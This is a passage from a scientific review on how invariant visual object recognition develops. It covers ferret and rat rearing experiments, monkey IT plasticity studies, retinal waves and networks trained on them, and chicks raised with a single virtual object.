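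Some recordings made for another purpose are relevant to that prediction. Roy, Osik and colleagues (2020), in *Synaptic and intrinsic mechanisms underlying development of cortical direction selectivity*, placed fine electrodes inside neurons of ferrets whose eyes were just opening. Of these neurons, 13 of 23 were complex, judging by how strongly their responses oscillated with a drifting grating, compared with 13 of 29 in ferrets up to a month older. Complex cells therefore appear to be at least as common before visual experience as after it.

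That is probably the best evidence that wiring produces the first invariance in the visual pathway without visual experience, but it is not strong. The samples are small, and nine of the 23 young neurons did not fire, so the researchers had to classify those nine by the voltage inside the cell. If responses at this age are as irregular as Trägenap and colleagues found, a simple cell whose responses did not stay in time with the grating could also be misclassified as complex. These ferrets had also spent a month with light coming through their eyelids, and their retinas had been spontaneously active for much of that time.

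In 2017 Michael Arcaro and Margaret Livingstone scanned the brains of newborn macaques, whose eyes are open from birth, and found that the visual areas already formed a series of maps extending into the temporal lobe. In these maps, neighbouring places in the cortex correspond to neighbouring places in the visual field. Such maps would help a brain to pool over position, because a neuron that collects its inputs from a small patch of cortex also collects them from a small patch of the visual field. But the maps group inputs only by position and do not select those that prefer the same feature.

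Arcaro, Livingstone and their co-workers raised macaques that never saw a face. The regions of IT that respond mainly to faces did not form in these animals, although their maps of the visual field were normal. However, Matteucci, Piasini and Zoccolan (2024) point out in *Unsupervised learning of mid-level visual representations* that in earlier studies, monkeys without experience of faces could still detect them. In one of those studies, monkeys also came to prefer the kind of face they commonly saw, human or monkey. So the content of experience has some influence on how monkeys respond to faces, even if the tendency to notice faces does not come from it.

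If template theory is right about what the face regions do, a monkey raised without seeing faces should have trouble recognising a new face after the head turns, but should tolerate shifts in position normally. Such monkeys lack face regions, which makes this prediction reasonable but does not directly test their tolerance to either change.

### A property that needs motion but may not be learned from it

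Many neurons in the V1 of cats and ferrets respond more strongly to an edge moving in one direction than in the opposite direction. This direction selectivity is a useful comparison for invariance because it depends on visual experience, and researchers have studied that dependence in unusual detail.

Ferrets have almost no direction selectivity when their eyes open. It develops over the next two weeks, but not in animals kept in the dark for that time. These animals still lack it after another two or three weeks in normal light. But a ferret with no previous visual experience can acquire it after three to six hours of exposure to a grating moving back and forth, even under anaesthesia. A flashing grating that stays in place does not have this effect.

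The neurons in these experiments seem to learn from motion, but a grating that moves equally in both directions can't determine which direction a neuron comes to prefer. Roy and colleagues found that small groups of neighbouring neurons shared very slight direction biases before training, and that these biases predicted which direction the neurons would prefer afterwards. Ferrets raised in the dark also had these biases.

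The researchers then trained ferrets with motion in one direction only. Neurons with a bias towards that direction became much more selective. Neurons with the opposite bias hardly changed, though Roy and colleagues concede that a few hours may be too short to reverse an existing bias. Neurons in places without a clear bias shifted somewhat towards the trained direction, which suggests that the training was partly instructive.

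They also built a model to check whether an instructive rule could produce the same pattern. The model's cortical neuron strengthens its synapses from cells that fire just before it, while inhibition grows with every stimulus and gradually silences the weaker inputs. After training in both directions, the neuron responded only to the direction of its initial bias. Amplifying a bias is therefore compatible with learning from the stimulus, so the researchers needed other tests.

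One test varied the speed of the gratings used to train ferrets. If neurons derived their tuning from what the animals saw, training with slow gratings should have produced neurons that prefer slow motion, but speed preferences did not change. In another test, the researchers used no visual stimuli and instead activated cortical neurons directly with light, in no particular pattern. Direction selectivity appeared within hours. This activation contained no information about motion, so the information about which direction each neuron would prefer must already have been in the circuit. Roy and colleagues conclude that experience is largely permissive for direction selectivity.

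The effect of altered visual experience may depend on age. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *An early phase of instructive plasticity before the typical onset*, showed unusual moving patterns for several hours to ferrets that had not yet had normal vision. In the least mature animals, neurons became selective for those patterns. In animals only days older, the same patterns produced ordinary direction selectivity. Closed eyelids might therefore protect the cortex from acquiring the wrong selectivity while it can still learn a wide range of patterns.

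Griswold and Van Hooser (2025), in *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex*, removed that protection by opening one or both eyes of ferrets at 25 days, roughly a week early, and keeping the animals awake in the laboratory for two hours on each of four days. A month or more later they recorded from V1. Neurons that received input from an eye opened early were slightly more selective for orientation than normal, at about 0.53 on an index where control animals averaged 0.42. Their preferences for coarse or fine gratings had hardly changed. The effects on timing were larger. When only one eye had been opened early, neurons driven by it responded to the slowest flicker at 35% of their maximum, compared with 20% in control animals. In these animals, spontaneous firing was also much higher in both hemispheres, even in cells driven by the eye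 that had opened on time.

Eight hours of vision at the wrong age had a lasting effect on how V1 processes timing but little lasting effect on how it processes shape. If complex cells learn by linking images that arrive close together in time, altered timing might also affect their tolerance to position. Griswold and Van Hooser were studying tuning, so this remains a guess.

Higher visual areas do not simply inherit what V1 has learned. According to *Early development of direction selectivity in higher visual cortex*, direction selectivity appears earlier in the ferret's PMLS, a motion area beyond V1, than in V1 itself, and stationary flashes are enough to promote it there. By contrast, *Development of visual motion integration involves coordination of multiple cortical stages* cites a study in which cats raised under strobe light, which removes normal motion, lost direction selectivity in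 PMLS. The experiments differed in species and in length of exposure, from a few hours of flashes in the ferrets to rearing under them in the cats, but the contrast is still a reason not to assume that a result from one area or species holds in another.

### Rats raised on scrambled films

Direct evidence that continuous vision matters for an invariance comes from rats. In *Unsupervised experience with temporal continuity of the visual environment is causally involved*, Matteucci and Zoccolan (2020) kept newborn rats in the dark except for repeated sessions in transparent cages surrounded by monitors. They did this throughout the critical period, the weeks after eye opening when experience changes the visual cortex most easily. One group watched natural films, and the other watched the same films with the frames in random order. Both groups saw the same edges, textures and contrasts, but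 only the first group saw an edge in one frame reappear nearby in the next. Neither group had a task or received rewards for watching.

The researchers then recorded from V1. Simple cells had developed normally in the rats raised on scrambled films, and neurons in both groups were equally sharply tuned for orientation. But the scrambled group had considerably fewer complex cells, and these cells worked less well. Its neurons were also worse at signalling an edge's orientation across different positions.

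This is close to what the trace rule predicts, since only the linking of positions depends on the order of the frames. It also agrees with Berkes and colleagues' prediction that simple cells would survive without that order. They cited earlier recordings from cats raised under a strobe light that flashed eight times a second. The cats' simple cells had wider receptive fields that were otherwise largely normal. Halvagal and Zenke's rule, which combines prediction with Hebbian learning, also reproduces the results from the rats.

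A second rearing study from the same laboratory extends the finding beyond V1. *Invariant visual object representations in the early postnatal and adult cortex*, a summary in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, reports that rats also need continuous vision for LL to develop normally. LL is the rat visual area whose activity best supports object recognition. Without continuity, neurons in V1 and LL failed to develop properties such as signalling orientation independently of position.

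Some of the complex cells that remained in the scrambled group may owe their tolerance to connections that formed under genetic control. But spontaneous activity before the eyes opened could also have trained them, and so could patterns within single frames, which were enough to produce some tolerance in Berkes and colleagues' model. The rats may also have seen some continuous motion, because they could move their eyes and heads, which would slide a frame across the retina while it stayed on the screen, and they could probably see their own paws.

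The count could equally underestimate what wiring supplies. Scrambled films teach a neuron with a trace the wrong associations, because a vertical edge on the left is as likely to precede a horizontal edge on the right as another vertical one. If a rat starts life with some complex cells, as the recordings from young ferrets suggest is possible, weeks of such films might make those cells lose their invariance. Recordings at eye opening would show whether the scrambled group had failed to gain complex cells or had lost them. The experiment therefore shows that the invariance depends on continuity, but not how much wiring and learning each contribute.

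SISSA's *Visual cortical neurophysiology*, the Trieste rat laboratory's page about its work, calls the role of early experience "instructive". That is a reasonable reading, because the defect was specific to complex cells. If the scrambled films had harmed the cortex in general, simple cells should have suffered too. But the ferret results are a reason for caution. Ferrets need to see moving stimuli to develop direction selectivity, and stimuli flashed in place do not help, yet the circuit had largely determined the outcome in advance. A rat's complex cells might likewise need smooth motion to complete a set of pooling connections that were already roughly in place. The scrambled films removed a source of information but did not offer the rats a different invariance to learn, as films in which edges reliably turned as they moved would. If neurons in rats raised on those films pooled vertical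 edges on the left with horizontal edges on the right, the case for instruction in V1 would be much stronger.

Matteucci and colleagues suggest an even more direct experiment. Researchers would use light to repeatedly activate a set of simple cells with the same preferred orientation but slightly offset receptive fields, and see whether a neuron that receives their signals becomes a complex cell. Part of the technique already exists. Matteucci and colleagues describe an experiment in which El-Boustani and co-workers showed awake mice a stimulus at one position while making a chosen V1 neuron fire. The neuron's receptive field moved towards that position. Synapses from inputs tuned to places near the stimulus grew, and neighbouring synapses shrank. This shows that the timing of activity can determine where a V1 neuron responds, though the experimenters supplied the neuron's spikes.

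### Teaching monkeys a false invariance

Nuo Li and James DiCarlo, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recorded from the IT of adult monkeys in an experiment that has not been done in the rat. They published two studies, on position in 2008 and on size in 2010, which form the core of Li's doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised learning of invariant object representation in primate visual cortex* (2011). The thesis argues that IT neurons learn their tolerance from temporal continuity. If they do, altering that continuity should make them learn the wrong tolerance.

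In the position experiment, an object appeared away from the monkey's centre of gaze, and the monkey moved its eyes to look at it. When the object appeared at one position, the experimenters swapped it for another during the eye movement, so the monkey repeatedly saw one object away from its centre of gaze and then a different one at the centre. When the object appeared at a control position, it stayed the same.

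The size experiment, as Crijns, Kaliukhovich and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Unsupervised Temporal Contiguity Experience Does Not Break the Invariance of Orientation Selectivity*, worked in a similar way but without the eye movement. A medium-sized object that reliably excited the neurons at the electrode appeared at the centre of gaze and changed size after 100 milliseconds. If it changed to one size, for example larger, it also became a different object that excited the neurons less. If it changed to the other size, it remained the same object.

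In both experiments, the neurons gradually lost their preference at the altered position or size and kept it at the control one. In the size experiment, the change was detectable after 100 exposures, or about 15 minutes. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* (Jia, Hong and DiCarlo, 2021) puts the rate of change at roughly 25% of the neurons' selectivity per hour. After about two hours, some neurons preferred the wrong object at the altered size. Li reports that the position and size effects were similar in magnitude and kept growing with exposure.

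A learning rule that makes responses to successive images more alike would produce this effect. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 spikes per second to a medium-sized car, 2 to a medium-sized dog, 8 to a large car and 4 to a large dog. In the altered exposures, the large dog follows the medium car and the large car follows the medium dog. If each block of exposures moves the response to the second image a tenth of the way towards the response to the first, the neuron's preference for the large car over the large dog falls from 4 spikes per second to 2.8, 1.7, 0.7 and then −0.1, so after four blocks it slightly prefers the large dog.

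This experience was instructive, because the neurons learned the particular pairing that the experimenters had invented. A permissive account cannot explain this, since no circuit could have been prewired to link a medium car to a large dog. Exposure alone also seems to be enough to produce the change. According to Matteucci and colleagues, the change did not depend on the size or timing of the monkey's reward, or on whether the monkey was engaged with the objects. It occurred both when one object abruptly replaced the other and when the first smoothly turned into the second while changing size.

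These experiments show that experience can undo an invariance within hours. This is a serious problem for the view that wiring alone supplies the invariances of IT. It is a smaller problem for the view that wiring builds them and experience then adjusts them, because the monkeys were adults whose neurons were already tolerant. A mechanism that can undo an invariance could also have built it, but the experiments don't show whether it did, because they didn't study the monkeys as infants.

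### From neurons to recognition

People show comparable but much smaller effects. In an earlier study of position, the altered exposures changed people's performance by only about 3%, compared with a change of 25% per hour in neurons. If IT neurons are the basis of recognition, this difference needs an explanation.

Jia and colleagues recruited people online and had them distinguish between two faces. In each test, one of the faces appeared for a tenth of a second, at varying positions and angles on a random background, and the person chose which face it had been. Between tests, people watched pairs of images in quick succession, a medium-sized face followed by one twice as large. The second image showed the other face for 102 people and the same face for 36. Each person saw up to 1,600 of these image pairs in an hour and a half to two hours.

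The researchers measured performance as d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as two stimuli become easier to tell apart. Initially, people averaged a d′ of 2.0 for the large faces, or about 84% correct if they favoured neither answer. People who saw the faces exchanged got worse at telling the large versions apart, and people who saw consistent pairs got better. Both effects levelled off after about 800 exposures. Another 37 people saw consistent pairs first, which improved their performance, and then exchanged pairs, which reduced it again.

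To compare these results with the monkeys', Jia and colleagues built a model that simulated a population of IT neurons, based on recordings. The neurons' responses changed according to a plasticity rule like the one in the example of the car and the dog. The researchers fitted this rule to the neural changes in the 2010 size experiment. They then used an established method to predict recognition from weighted sums of the simulated responses. They did not adjust the model to fit the new human data, but it still largely predicted the direction, size and time course of the average changes.

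It also helps explain why the effects on behaviour had seemed so small. People's performance changed most on pairs of medium difficulty and less on pairs with an initial d′ below 0.5 or above 2.5. On an easy pair, an observer whose neurons have become somewhat less selective will still nearly always choose correctly, and occasional lapses of attention hide any remaining change.

The agreement is impressive, given that the recordings came from monkeys looking at very different kinds of object and the behaviour came from people looking at similar faces. But the link between them depends on simulated neurons. The model shows that plasticity of the measured size would be enough to account for the behaviour, but it cannot rule out other changes elsewhere in the brain.

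People's learning was also narrow. Performance hardly changed for two control faces that they had not seen during exposure, or for small versions of the exposed faces. By the definitions used here, the exposures altered a stimulus-specific invariance. If the same mechanism builds invariances in infancy, it would build them object by object, or at least part by part, and something else would have to extend them to new objects. However, a learner capable of generalising might reasonably not do so here, because one strange pair of faces is weak evidence about faces in general and conflicts with a lifetime of seeing ordinary objects.

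### Why adult rats did not learn the same lesson

Crijns and colleagues adapted the monkey experiment to V1, where neurons generally keep their preferred orientation whether a grating's bands are broad or narrow. They tried to break this tolerance in eight adult rats and found no effect. A grating filled the screen for 200 milliseconds, and another with broader or narrower bands followed immediately. For three rats, the orientation changed by 90° whenever the pair included the narrow bands, and for the other five, it changed whenever the pair included the broad ones. In the remaining pairs, the orientation stayed the same. A full session lasted 48 minutes, with 400 repetitions of each of eight pairs, and the rats went through several sessions.

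The researchers compared 239 neurons recorded before any exposure with 234 recorded afterwards. Tolerance was no lower for the altered band width than for the control width. The neurons' responses during the exposures were sensitive to the change of orientation, so a failure to detect the manipulation does not explain this result.

Matteucci and colleagues attribute the difference to age and brain area. In their view, V1 learns its basic features early in life and then keeps them stable because every later area builds on them, while IT has to keep adapting to new objects. This fits the findings that scrambled films affected V1 in young rats and that IT changed in adult monkeys. It would also make sense, because if an adult's edge detectors changed with every hour of unusual visual experience, everything downstream would have to be relearned.

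The explanation is plausible but hasn't had a clean test. Crijns and colleagues cite evidence that adult V1 is not completely fixed, from work in which adult mice changed their orientation tuning after seeing too much of one orientation. The experiments also differ in more than the area and the age. Li and DiCarlo chose objects to suit the neurons at each electrode and followed the same site through the exposures. Crijns and colleagues used one fixed set of gratings for every neuron and compared different neurons before and after, so they were more likely to miss a small effect. Tolerance to band width may also arise differently from tolerance to position. A real edge contains broad and fine detail at the same orientation and the same moment, so a neuron could learn to link them without relying on the order in which they appear. Showing the same gratings to young rats, or shifts of position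 to adult ones, would help to separate these possibilities.

### An object learned in one place

None of these experiments tested what happens when an animal sees an object it has never seen move. David Cox and James DiCarlo came closest in 2008. They trained adult monkeys to distinguish new, very similar objects that appeared at only one position on the retina. Then they recorded from IT while showing the objects at that position and at a carefully matched position where the monkeys had never seen them.

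IT neurons distinguished the objects better at the trained position than at the other one. If tolerance to position came entirely from fixed pooling connections, whatever the neurons had learned about the objects would have been available at both positions. The neurons showed no such difference for other objects mixed in with the trained ones, so the monkeys were not simply paying more attention to the trained position. Cox and DiCarlo concluded that, at least under some conditions, the selectivity of IT neurons does not transfer fully to a new position.

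A convolutional network that averages over all positions would have transferred all its learning to other positions. The monkeys' result is therefore evidence against the brain combining perfect weight sharing with complete pooling below the stage where learning occurs. It fits better with VisNet, whose neurons do not share weights.

But the learning did partly transfer. The objects were hard to tell apart, so the monkeys probably relied on fine details, and tolerance for fine details may reach less far than tolerance for overall shape. Template theory allows for this. A neuron that pools coarse features over a wide area and fine ones over a narrow area would respond to an unfamiliar spiky object anywhere, but would distinguish it from a similar object only near the place where the monkey had learned the difference. Tolerance may also have existed before training, which then strengthened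 synapses from neurons in earlier areas that respond to only part of the visual field.

Ordinary IT neurons have limited tolerance. Li notes that some have receptive fields only a couple of degrees wide, about the width of two fingers at arm's length, and that most change their firing rate when an object moves. Their order of preference usually stays the same. A neuron that prefers a cup to a shoe on the left will generally prefer it on the right as well, even if it fires less to both, and a population of such neurons can identify the cup in either place. An inherited or early-learned architecture might supply this rough ordering when a new object is first seen, and later views of the object in other places might sharpen it. The adult monkeys in Cox and DiCarlo's experiment had years of visual experience, however, so even the partial transfer of their learning could have come from watching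 other things move.

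## Activity before the eyes open

An animal raised in the dark cannot see, but its retina is still active. During development, small groups of retinal cells fire spontaneously, and the activity spreads to their neighbours in what are called retinal waves. If a ferret already has complex cells when its eyes open, they may have formed under genetic control, or its neurons may have learned from the waves which inputs to pool.

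### How the waves arise and travel

In mice, the waves begin a few days before birth and continue until about the time the eyes open, two weeks after birth. *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* describes three stages. Before birth, the activity is diffuse and spreads partly through gap junctions, which connect cells electrically. For roughly the first ten days after birth, starburst amacrine cells excite one another with acetylcholine, and slow waves cross large areas of the retina about once a minute. Then bipolar cells produce faster waves by releasing glutamate.

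A simple circuit is enough to make such waves. *Retinal Wave Behavior through Activity-Dependent Refractory Periods* (Godfrey and Swindale, 2007) models amacrine cells that become active at random and excite nearby cells. The more input a cell receives while active, the less responsive it is afterwards and the longer it takes to start activity again. The waves start at random points, and their borders never repeat.

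Ganglion cells carry the waves out of the eye to the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps direct eye and head movements, and to the thalamus, which relays the signals to V1. In 2012, Ackman and co-workers imaged the waves in living mice. According to *An Evolutionarily Conserved Mechanism for Activity-Dependent Visual Circuit Development*, activity in the colliculus matched the retinal waves in space and time. The real waves also had preferred starting places, unlike those in Godfrey and Swindale's model.

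Within a small receptive field, a passing wave front is much like a moving edge. It excites simple cells with the same preferred orientation one after another, as the trace rule requires. Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008) call this kind of process "innate learning" in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, and propose that the visual system learns from its own activity before vision and then, in a similar way, from images.

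### What happens when the waves change

Some mice lack part of an acetylcholine receptor and so have no acetylcholine-driven retinal waves in the first week after birth. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity on the development* reports that their retinas almost completely lost selectivity for horizontal motion, although the cells that normally have this selectivity were present and responded to light. In mice with normal waves, the retina's map of preferred directions matured properly without visual experience. Selectivity for horizontal motion therefore needs early activity but not vision. The waves may only allow this selectivity to develop, rather than shape it, since the researchers tested three likely mechanisms and could not explain how the waves produce it.

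Changing the pattern of the waves is a better test of whether they are instructive. In 2021, Ge and colleagues reported that mouse waves tend to travel from the temporal side of the retina, nearest the ear, towards the nasal side for a few days in the second week after birth. May, Dauphin and Gjorgjieva (2024), in *Pre-training artificial neural networks with spontaneous retinal activity improves motion prediction*, explain that this resembles the image motion an animal sees when it moves forward. As a mouse runs past a plant, the plant drifts from the front of the mouse's view towards the side. The eye's lens reverses the image, so on the retina the plant's image moves from temporal to nasal. When Ge and colleagues disrupted this directional bias, neurons in the superior colliculus became less selective for direction.

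The result suggests that the content of the waves matters, but it has another possible explanation. The bias depends on inhibition from starburst cells, which also make retinal neurons selective for direction in adults. Disrupting the bias might therefore have affected the colliculus by altering this selectivity in the retina. Waves made to run backwards would give clearer evidence if they produced neurons that preferred backward motion.

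Experiments on the cortex have similar problems. In *Disruption of Cholinergic Retinal Waves Alters Visual Cortex Development and Function*, Burbridge, Ratliff and colleagues (2024) note that earlier researchers had used drugs, removed the eyes or deleted a receptor gene, and that the results were difficult to interpret. Removing the eyes, for instance, eliminates every signal from them, not only the waves. Burbridge and colleagues found that disrupting the waves altered the development and function of the visual cortex.

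Some visual circuitry can form without neuronal activity. *Neuronal activity is not required for the initial formation and maturation* (2015) reports that cortical neurons genetically silenced throughout development still developed orientation selectivity, although later changes to it depended on spontaneous activity. A Hebbian rule requires the receiving neuron to fire, so it is unlikely to have produced the initial selectivity. Waves could still have organised the inputs before they reached the cortex. *Nature over Nurture* reports that working circuits for visually guided swimming form in zebrafish without developmental activity.

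These experiments show that waves influence some kinds of selectivity and that other kinds can begin without waves. None of them measured tolerance to position, so they don't show whether waves produce complex cells.

### Complex cells from simulated waves

Sven Dähne, Niko Wilbert and Laurenz Wiskott used a simulation to study that question in *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells*. They generated waves with Godfrey and Swindale's model, using settings that matched the size and speed of waves in young mice. The simulated retina had 128 by 128 amacrine cells, each either active or silent. They recorded 15 minutes of activity, or 3,600 frames, and divided the retina into 289 overlapping patches of 16 by 16 cells. The recordings from these patches, joined end to end, lasted about 72 hours.

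They then applied slow feature analysis to the films, searching among functions that could include products of up to two inputs. Of the 50 slowest units, 45 counted as complex cells by the measure physiologists usually use, the ratio of oscillation to mean response.

The researchers also found pairs of filters a quarter of a cycle apart, as in the energy model, in about half of the units trained on the simulated waves. All 50 units trained on films of images that only shifted had such pairs. The simulated waves also grew, shrank and changed shape, which probably explains why some units trained on them had a different structure.

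Most of the units responded steadily as a grating's phase changed, although they had never received gratings during training. This is a small example of generalised invariance, because neurons that learn from wave fronts could tolerate shifts in edges and stripes that an animal has not yet seen. However, the shifts were confined to one small patch of retina.

The method also contributed to the result, because Dähne and colleagues allowed squares and products, which gave the search the ingredients of the energy model. The search still had to find the right filters and pair them. Slow feature analysis is not a model of how synapses change, and it made the units more selective for orientation than real neurons usually are. The amount of training is less of a problem. The simulation pooled films from many places, whereas a real neuron would receive waves from only one, but the neuron could collect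 72 hours of waves in three days.

From this simulation, Dähne and colleagues predict that complex cells exist at birth or soon after. Researchers had already looked for such cells in kittens, with conflicting results. Hubel and Wiesel had found receptive fields resembling those of complex cells in an eight-day-old kitten. *Development of spatial receptive-field organization and orientation selectivity in kitten striate cortex* also reports simple and complex cells from eight days. Two kittens kept in the dark until a month old had normally organised receptive fields.

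Other studies found few or no complex cells this early. *Innate and environmental factors in the development of the kitten* describes 771 cells from 25 kittens, some of which had never seen visual patterns. In those kittens, the cells that were truly selective for orientation were almost always simple. Albus and Wolf (1984), in *Early Post-Natal Development of Neuronal Function in the Kitten's Visual Cortex*, recorded from 612 neurons in kittens aged 6 to 24 days and concluded that complex fields develop late. In kittens under two weeks old, they rarely found responsive neurons in some cortical layers, so whether researchers find complex cells could depend on how deep they record.

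Recordings from young ferrets partially tested the prediction and support it. But even conclusive evidence of complex cells at eye opening would not show that waves had produced them. Dähne and colleagues proposed testing this by blocking the natural waves and replaying recorded ones through the retina with the frames in random order. If neurons learn from the order of the frames, complex cells should be disrupted more than simple cells, as they were in the rats raised on scrambled films. Nobody appears to have done this experiment before eye opening.

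### Networks trained on waves

Training on retinal waves can also improve an artificial network's tolerance to shifts in photographs. In *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry*, Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues (2023) trained one convolutional network on about 60,000 frames of real waves from four mouse retinas and others on simulated waves. The networks learned to give similar outputs to successive frames and different outputs to frames from separate waves.

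The researchers then fixed the networks' weights and trained a simple classifier on their outputs. In one task, the classifier had to identify ten photographs shifted by up to 16 pixels in each direction. Training on waves improved accuracy more on this task than on recognising object categories or recoloured photographs. Real and simulated waves worked about equally well. Networks trained on waves with the frames in random order did worse on the shifted photographs than networks with random weights.

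This is more direct evidence about invariance than a measure of orientation selectivity, but the classifier saw 5,000 shifted copies of each photograph during its own training. The experiment shows that wave training makes shifted copies of one image easier to separate from copies of another, but it does not test whether the network could recognise a photograph at a new position after seeing it at only one. The network was also convolutional, so the waves improved a system that already shared its weights across positions.

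May and colleagues trained networks to predict the next frame of a film. Networks trained first on waves learned faster from films of a simulated corridor and films from a camera on a cat's head. After full training on the corridor films, all the networks performed about equally well. Waves without a preferred direction also helped, and moving squares worked about as well as waves, so the important feature for this task seems to have been a continuously moving front. The directional bias that Ge and colleagues found may matter for particular neurons without being necessary for this more general benefit.

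In *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) asked whether waves could organise a network without convolutional layers. They trained small vision transformers with four to six layers on 10,000 to 160,000 simulated images of waves, using wave settings for chicks. Training made the outputs similar for images from the same 300-millisecond window and different for images further apart in time.

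They tested the trained networks for three features of newborn visual systems:

- **Edges in early layers.** The researchers showed lines at ten orientations and checked whether more similar orientations produced more similar responses.
- **Shapes in later layers.** Using objects in four shapes and four colours, they checked whether responses were more alike for objects of the same shape or of the same colour.
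- **Larger receptive fields in later layers.** They calculated how widely the pixels that influenced each layer's central units spread across the image.

Networks trained on waves developed all three features, which untrained networks lacked. More training images generally strengthened the features. The features did not appear when the researchers scrambled the order of the images. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a generic learner can develop this organisation from prenatal experience, without built-in assumptions about space. In their view, this makes it "unnecessary to postulate a central role for genes" in guiding the organisation.

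The experiment shows that continuous waves can organise this kind of network, but not that the network acquired the invariances at issue. A simple cell could pass the edge test and still respond to a line at only one position. The shape test involves some tolerance to colour, but the objects did not change position, size or viewpoint. A large receptive field makes tolerance to position possible, but a neuron that receives input from the whole image can still respond differently to an object at each position. For the edge and shape tests, the researchers also averaged each intermediate layer's responses over all image patches, which discards much of the information about position.

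The network also had a built-in assumption about space. A vision transformer applies the same weights to every patch of an image, and each image here had 64 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, so every detector was available in 64 places. Encoding the patches this way is equivalent to a convolution whose filter moves eight pixels at a time. The network adds information about each patch's position, so it can still learn to treat positions differently.

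Weight sharing alone did not produce the three features, since the untrained networks lacked them. A transformer also does not restrict its early layers to small regions, so the growth in receptive fields probably came from training. But to show that waves are enough without a spatial assumption, the researchers would need to get the same results from a network with separate weights at every position, then test that network with moving objects.

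The scrambled control also needs careful interpretation, because training on images in scrambled order forces the network to give similar outputs to unrelated images. This may do harm as well as remove useful information. Edge detectors do not always need ordered images. Albert and colleagues' method learned filters resembling simple cells from static wave images. Rats raised on scrambled films also kept normal orientation selectivity, although their retinal waves before eye opening had been continuous.

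### Inherited training data

*ReWaRD*, which trained convolutional networks on simulated waves, describes the waves as a "data driven inductive bias". The phrase also applies to animals. Inherited circuits produce the waves, so a genome can influence what neurons learn by specifying the data as well as the connections. This requires little genetic information, because a few rules for amacrine cells can generate an endless supply of moving edges.

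Waves therefore weaken the case for treating tolerance at eye opening as evidence of inherited pooling connections. They also weaken Pandey and colleagues' argument that genes have no central role, because even if a network learned everything from waves, inherited circuits would generate those waves. An animal would also have to inherit a suitable learning rule and enough initial wiring for the waves to reach the right neurons.

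Neurons can learn only some invariances from retinal waves. The moving front of a wave shows how an edge changes position, so it could help to build complex cells. It contains no information about how a head looks from behind or a chair from the side, so tolerance to changes in viewpoint must come from later experience or from assumptions that the waves do not supply.

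## Chicks raised with a single object, and networks given the same views

Much of the evidence about how tolerance to viewpoint begins comes from domestic chicks. A chick can walk and feed itself on its first day without a parent, so researchers can hatch it in darkness, carry it to its cage using night-vision goggles, and control every object it sees from then on. A newborn rat or monkey, however, needs its mother, and sees her from many angles and distances as she moves. If it later recognises objects from new angles, it may have learned to do so by watching her.

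Chicks also imprint, becoming attached to an object they see soon after hatching and trying to stay near it. Researchers can therefore test recognition without training or reward by showing a chick two objects and seeing which one it stays near. After the critical period for imprinting ends, they can test a chick more than a hundred times with little change in what it has learned. Bird and mammal brains look different, but Wood and Wood (2015) point out in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* that one visual area in the chick's forebrain has an orderly map of the visual field and neurons selective for orientation, much like V1.

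### One object, seen from one side

*Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations* (Wood, 2013) reports the first of these experiments, in which chicks were raised with a single object seen from a limited range of angles. Each of the 35 chicks lived alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. For the first week, one screen at a time showed a virtual object turning back and forth through 60° every six seconds. The chamber contained no other objects, and even the food was loose grain, which does not keep a fixed shape.

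In the second week, the two screens regularly showed the chick's own object and an unfamiliar one for 20 minutes, and a camera recorded which screen the chick stayed near. The chick's object appeared in the familiar range of viewpoints and in 11 new ones, some made by turning it around different axes. The chicks recognised it from the new viewpoints too, even when those views differed more from the familiar images, pixel by pixel, than the unfamiliar object did. Wood concluded that chicks hatch with powerful machinery for recognising objects despite changes in viewpoint.

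The result counts against the view that tolerance extends only to changes an animal has often seen. These chicks had never seen any object turn through more than 60°, yet they recognised one from viewpoints well outside that range. But they had a week to learn before the tests began, so the experiment shows how far their tolerance extended beyond their experience, not that they had it at hatching. They also had plenty of practice with other changes, because the object's image moved, grew and tilted whenever a chick walked or moved its head. And they only had to tell two objects apart. A chick could do that by recognising a single distinctive part visible from many sides, without knowing the shape of the whole object.

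### Three still pictures

Wood and Wood gave ten chicks much less to learn from than chicks had in the 2013 study, where the object turned smoothly through 72 different images. Each chick saw only three pictures of an object, one from the front and one from 15° to either side. The picture changed once a second, so the object seemed to rock back and forth in jumps. The tests covered 27 ranges of viewpoint, with the object turned or tilted by up to 60°, and each chick completed 189 trials.

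The chicks spent more time near their own object in 59% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Six of the ten individually did better than chance, or five excluding trials with familiar views. All ten had imprinted, since they stayed close to their object when the other screen was blank. Some chicks were therefore attached to an object they could not reliably recognise from other sides.

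The test was harder than a score of 59% suggests, because the unfamiliar object always appeared from the same angles as the pictures the chick had grown up with, which made it look more like those pictures. Wood and Wood calculated that a chick comparing pixels would have chosen correctly in only 20% of the combinations of object and viewpoint range, and one comparing the responses of simulated complex cells in 28%. On average, the real chicks favoured the correct object in 35 of the 54 combinations, or 65%. They also preferred their own object when it appeared from the familiar angles, so they were not simply attracted to whatever looked newer. The tolerance of complex cells alone therefore does not explain their choices.

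The chicks did no worse when the object tilted further from the familiar view. Template theory, in which each cell responds only to views near its own angle, would suggest a decline. But the scores were so close to chance that a moderate decline would be hard to detect.

### Fast, jerky and line-drawn objects

Other chicks grew up with objects whose motion or appearance was unnatural. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (Wood and Wood, 2024) summarises the experiments on motion. When the object moved too quickly, the chicks' memory of it was distorted in the direction of the motion, and they did not recognise it from new viewpoints or at new speeds. When it changed in a jerky way, they became worse at telling it apart from other objects.

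In the 2024 study, the objects moved slowly and smoothly, but some chicks saw them only as line drawings, without colour, texture or shading. In one experiment, 12 chicks grew up with a drawing turning through 60°, and 11 had grown up with the same objects shown with realistic surfaces. All 11 recognised their object across changes in viewpoint. The chicks raised with drawings were at chance as a group, although four did somewhat better. Letting the drawing turn through a full 360° did not help, as only one of ten chicks then recognised its object when the object turned around a new axis.

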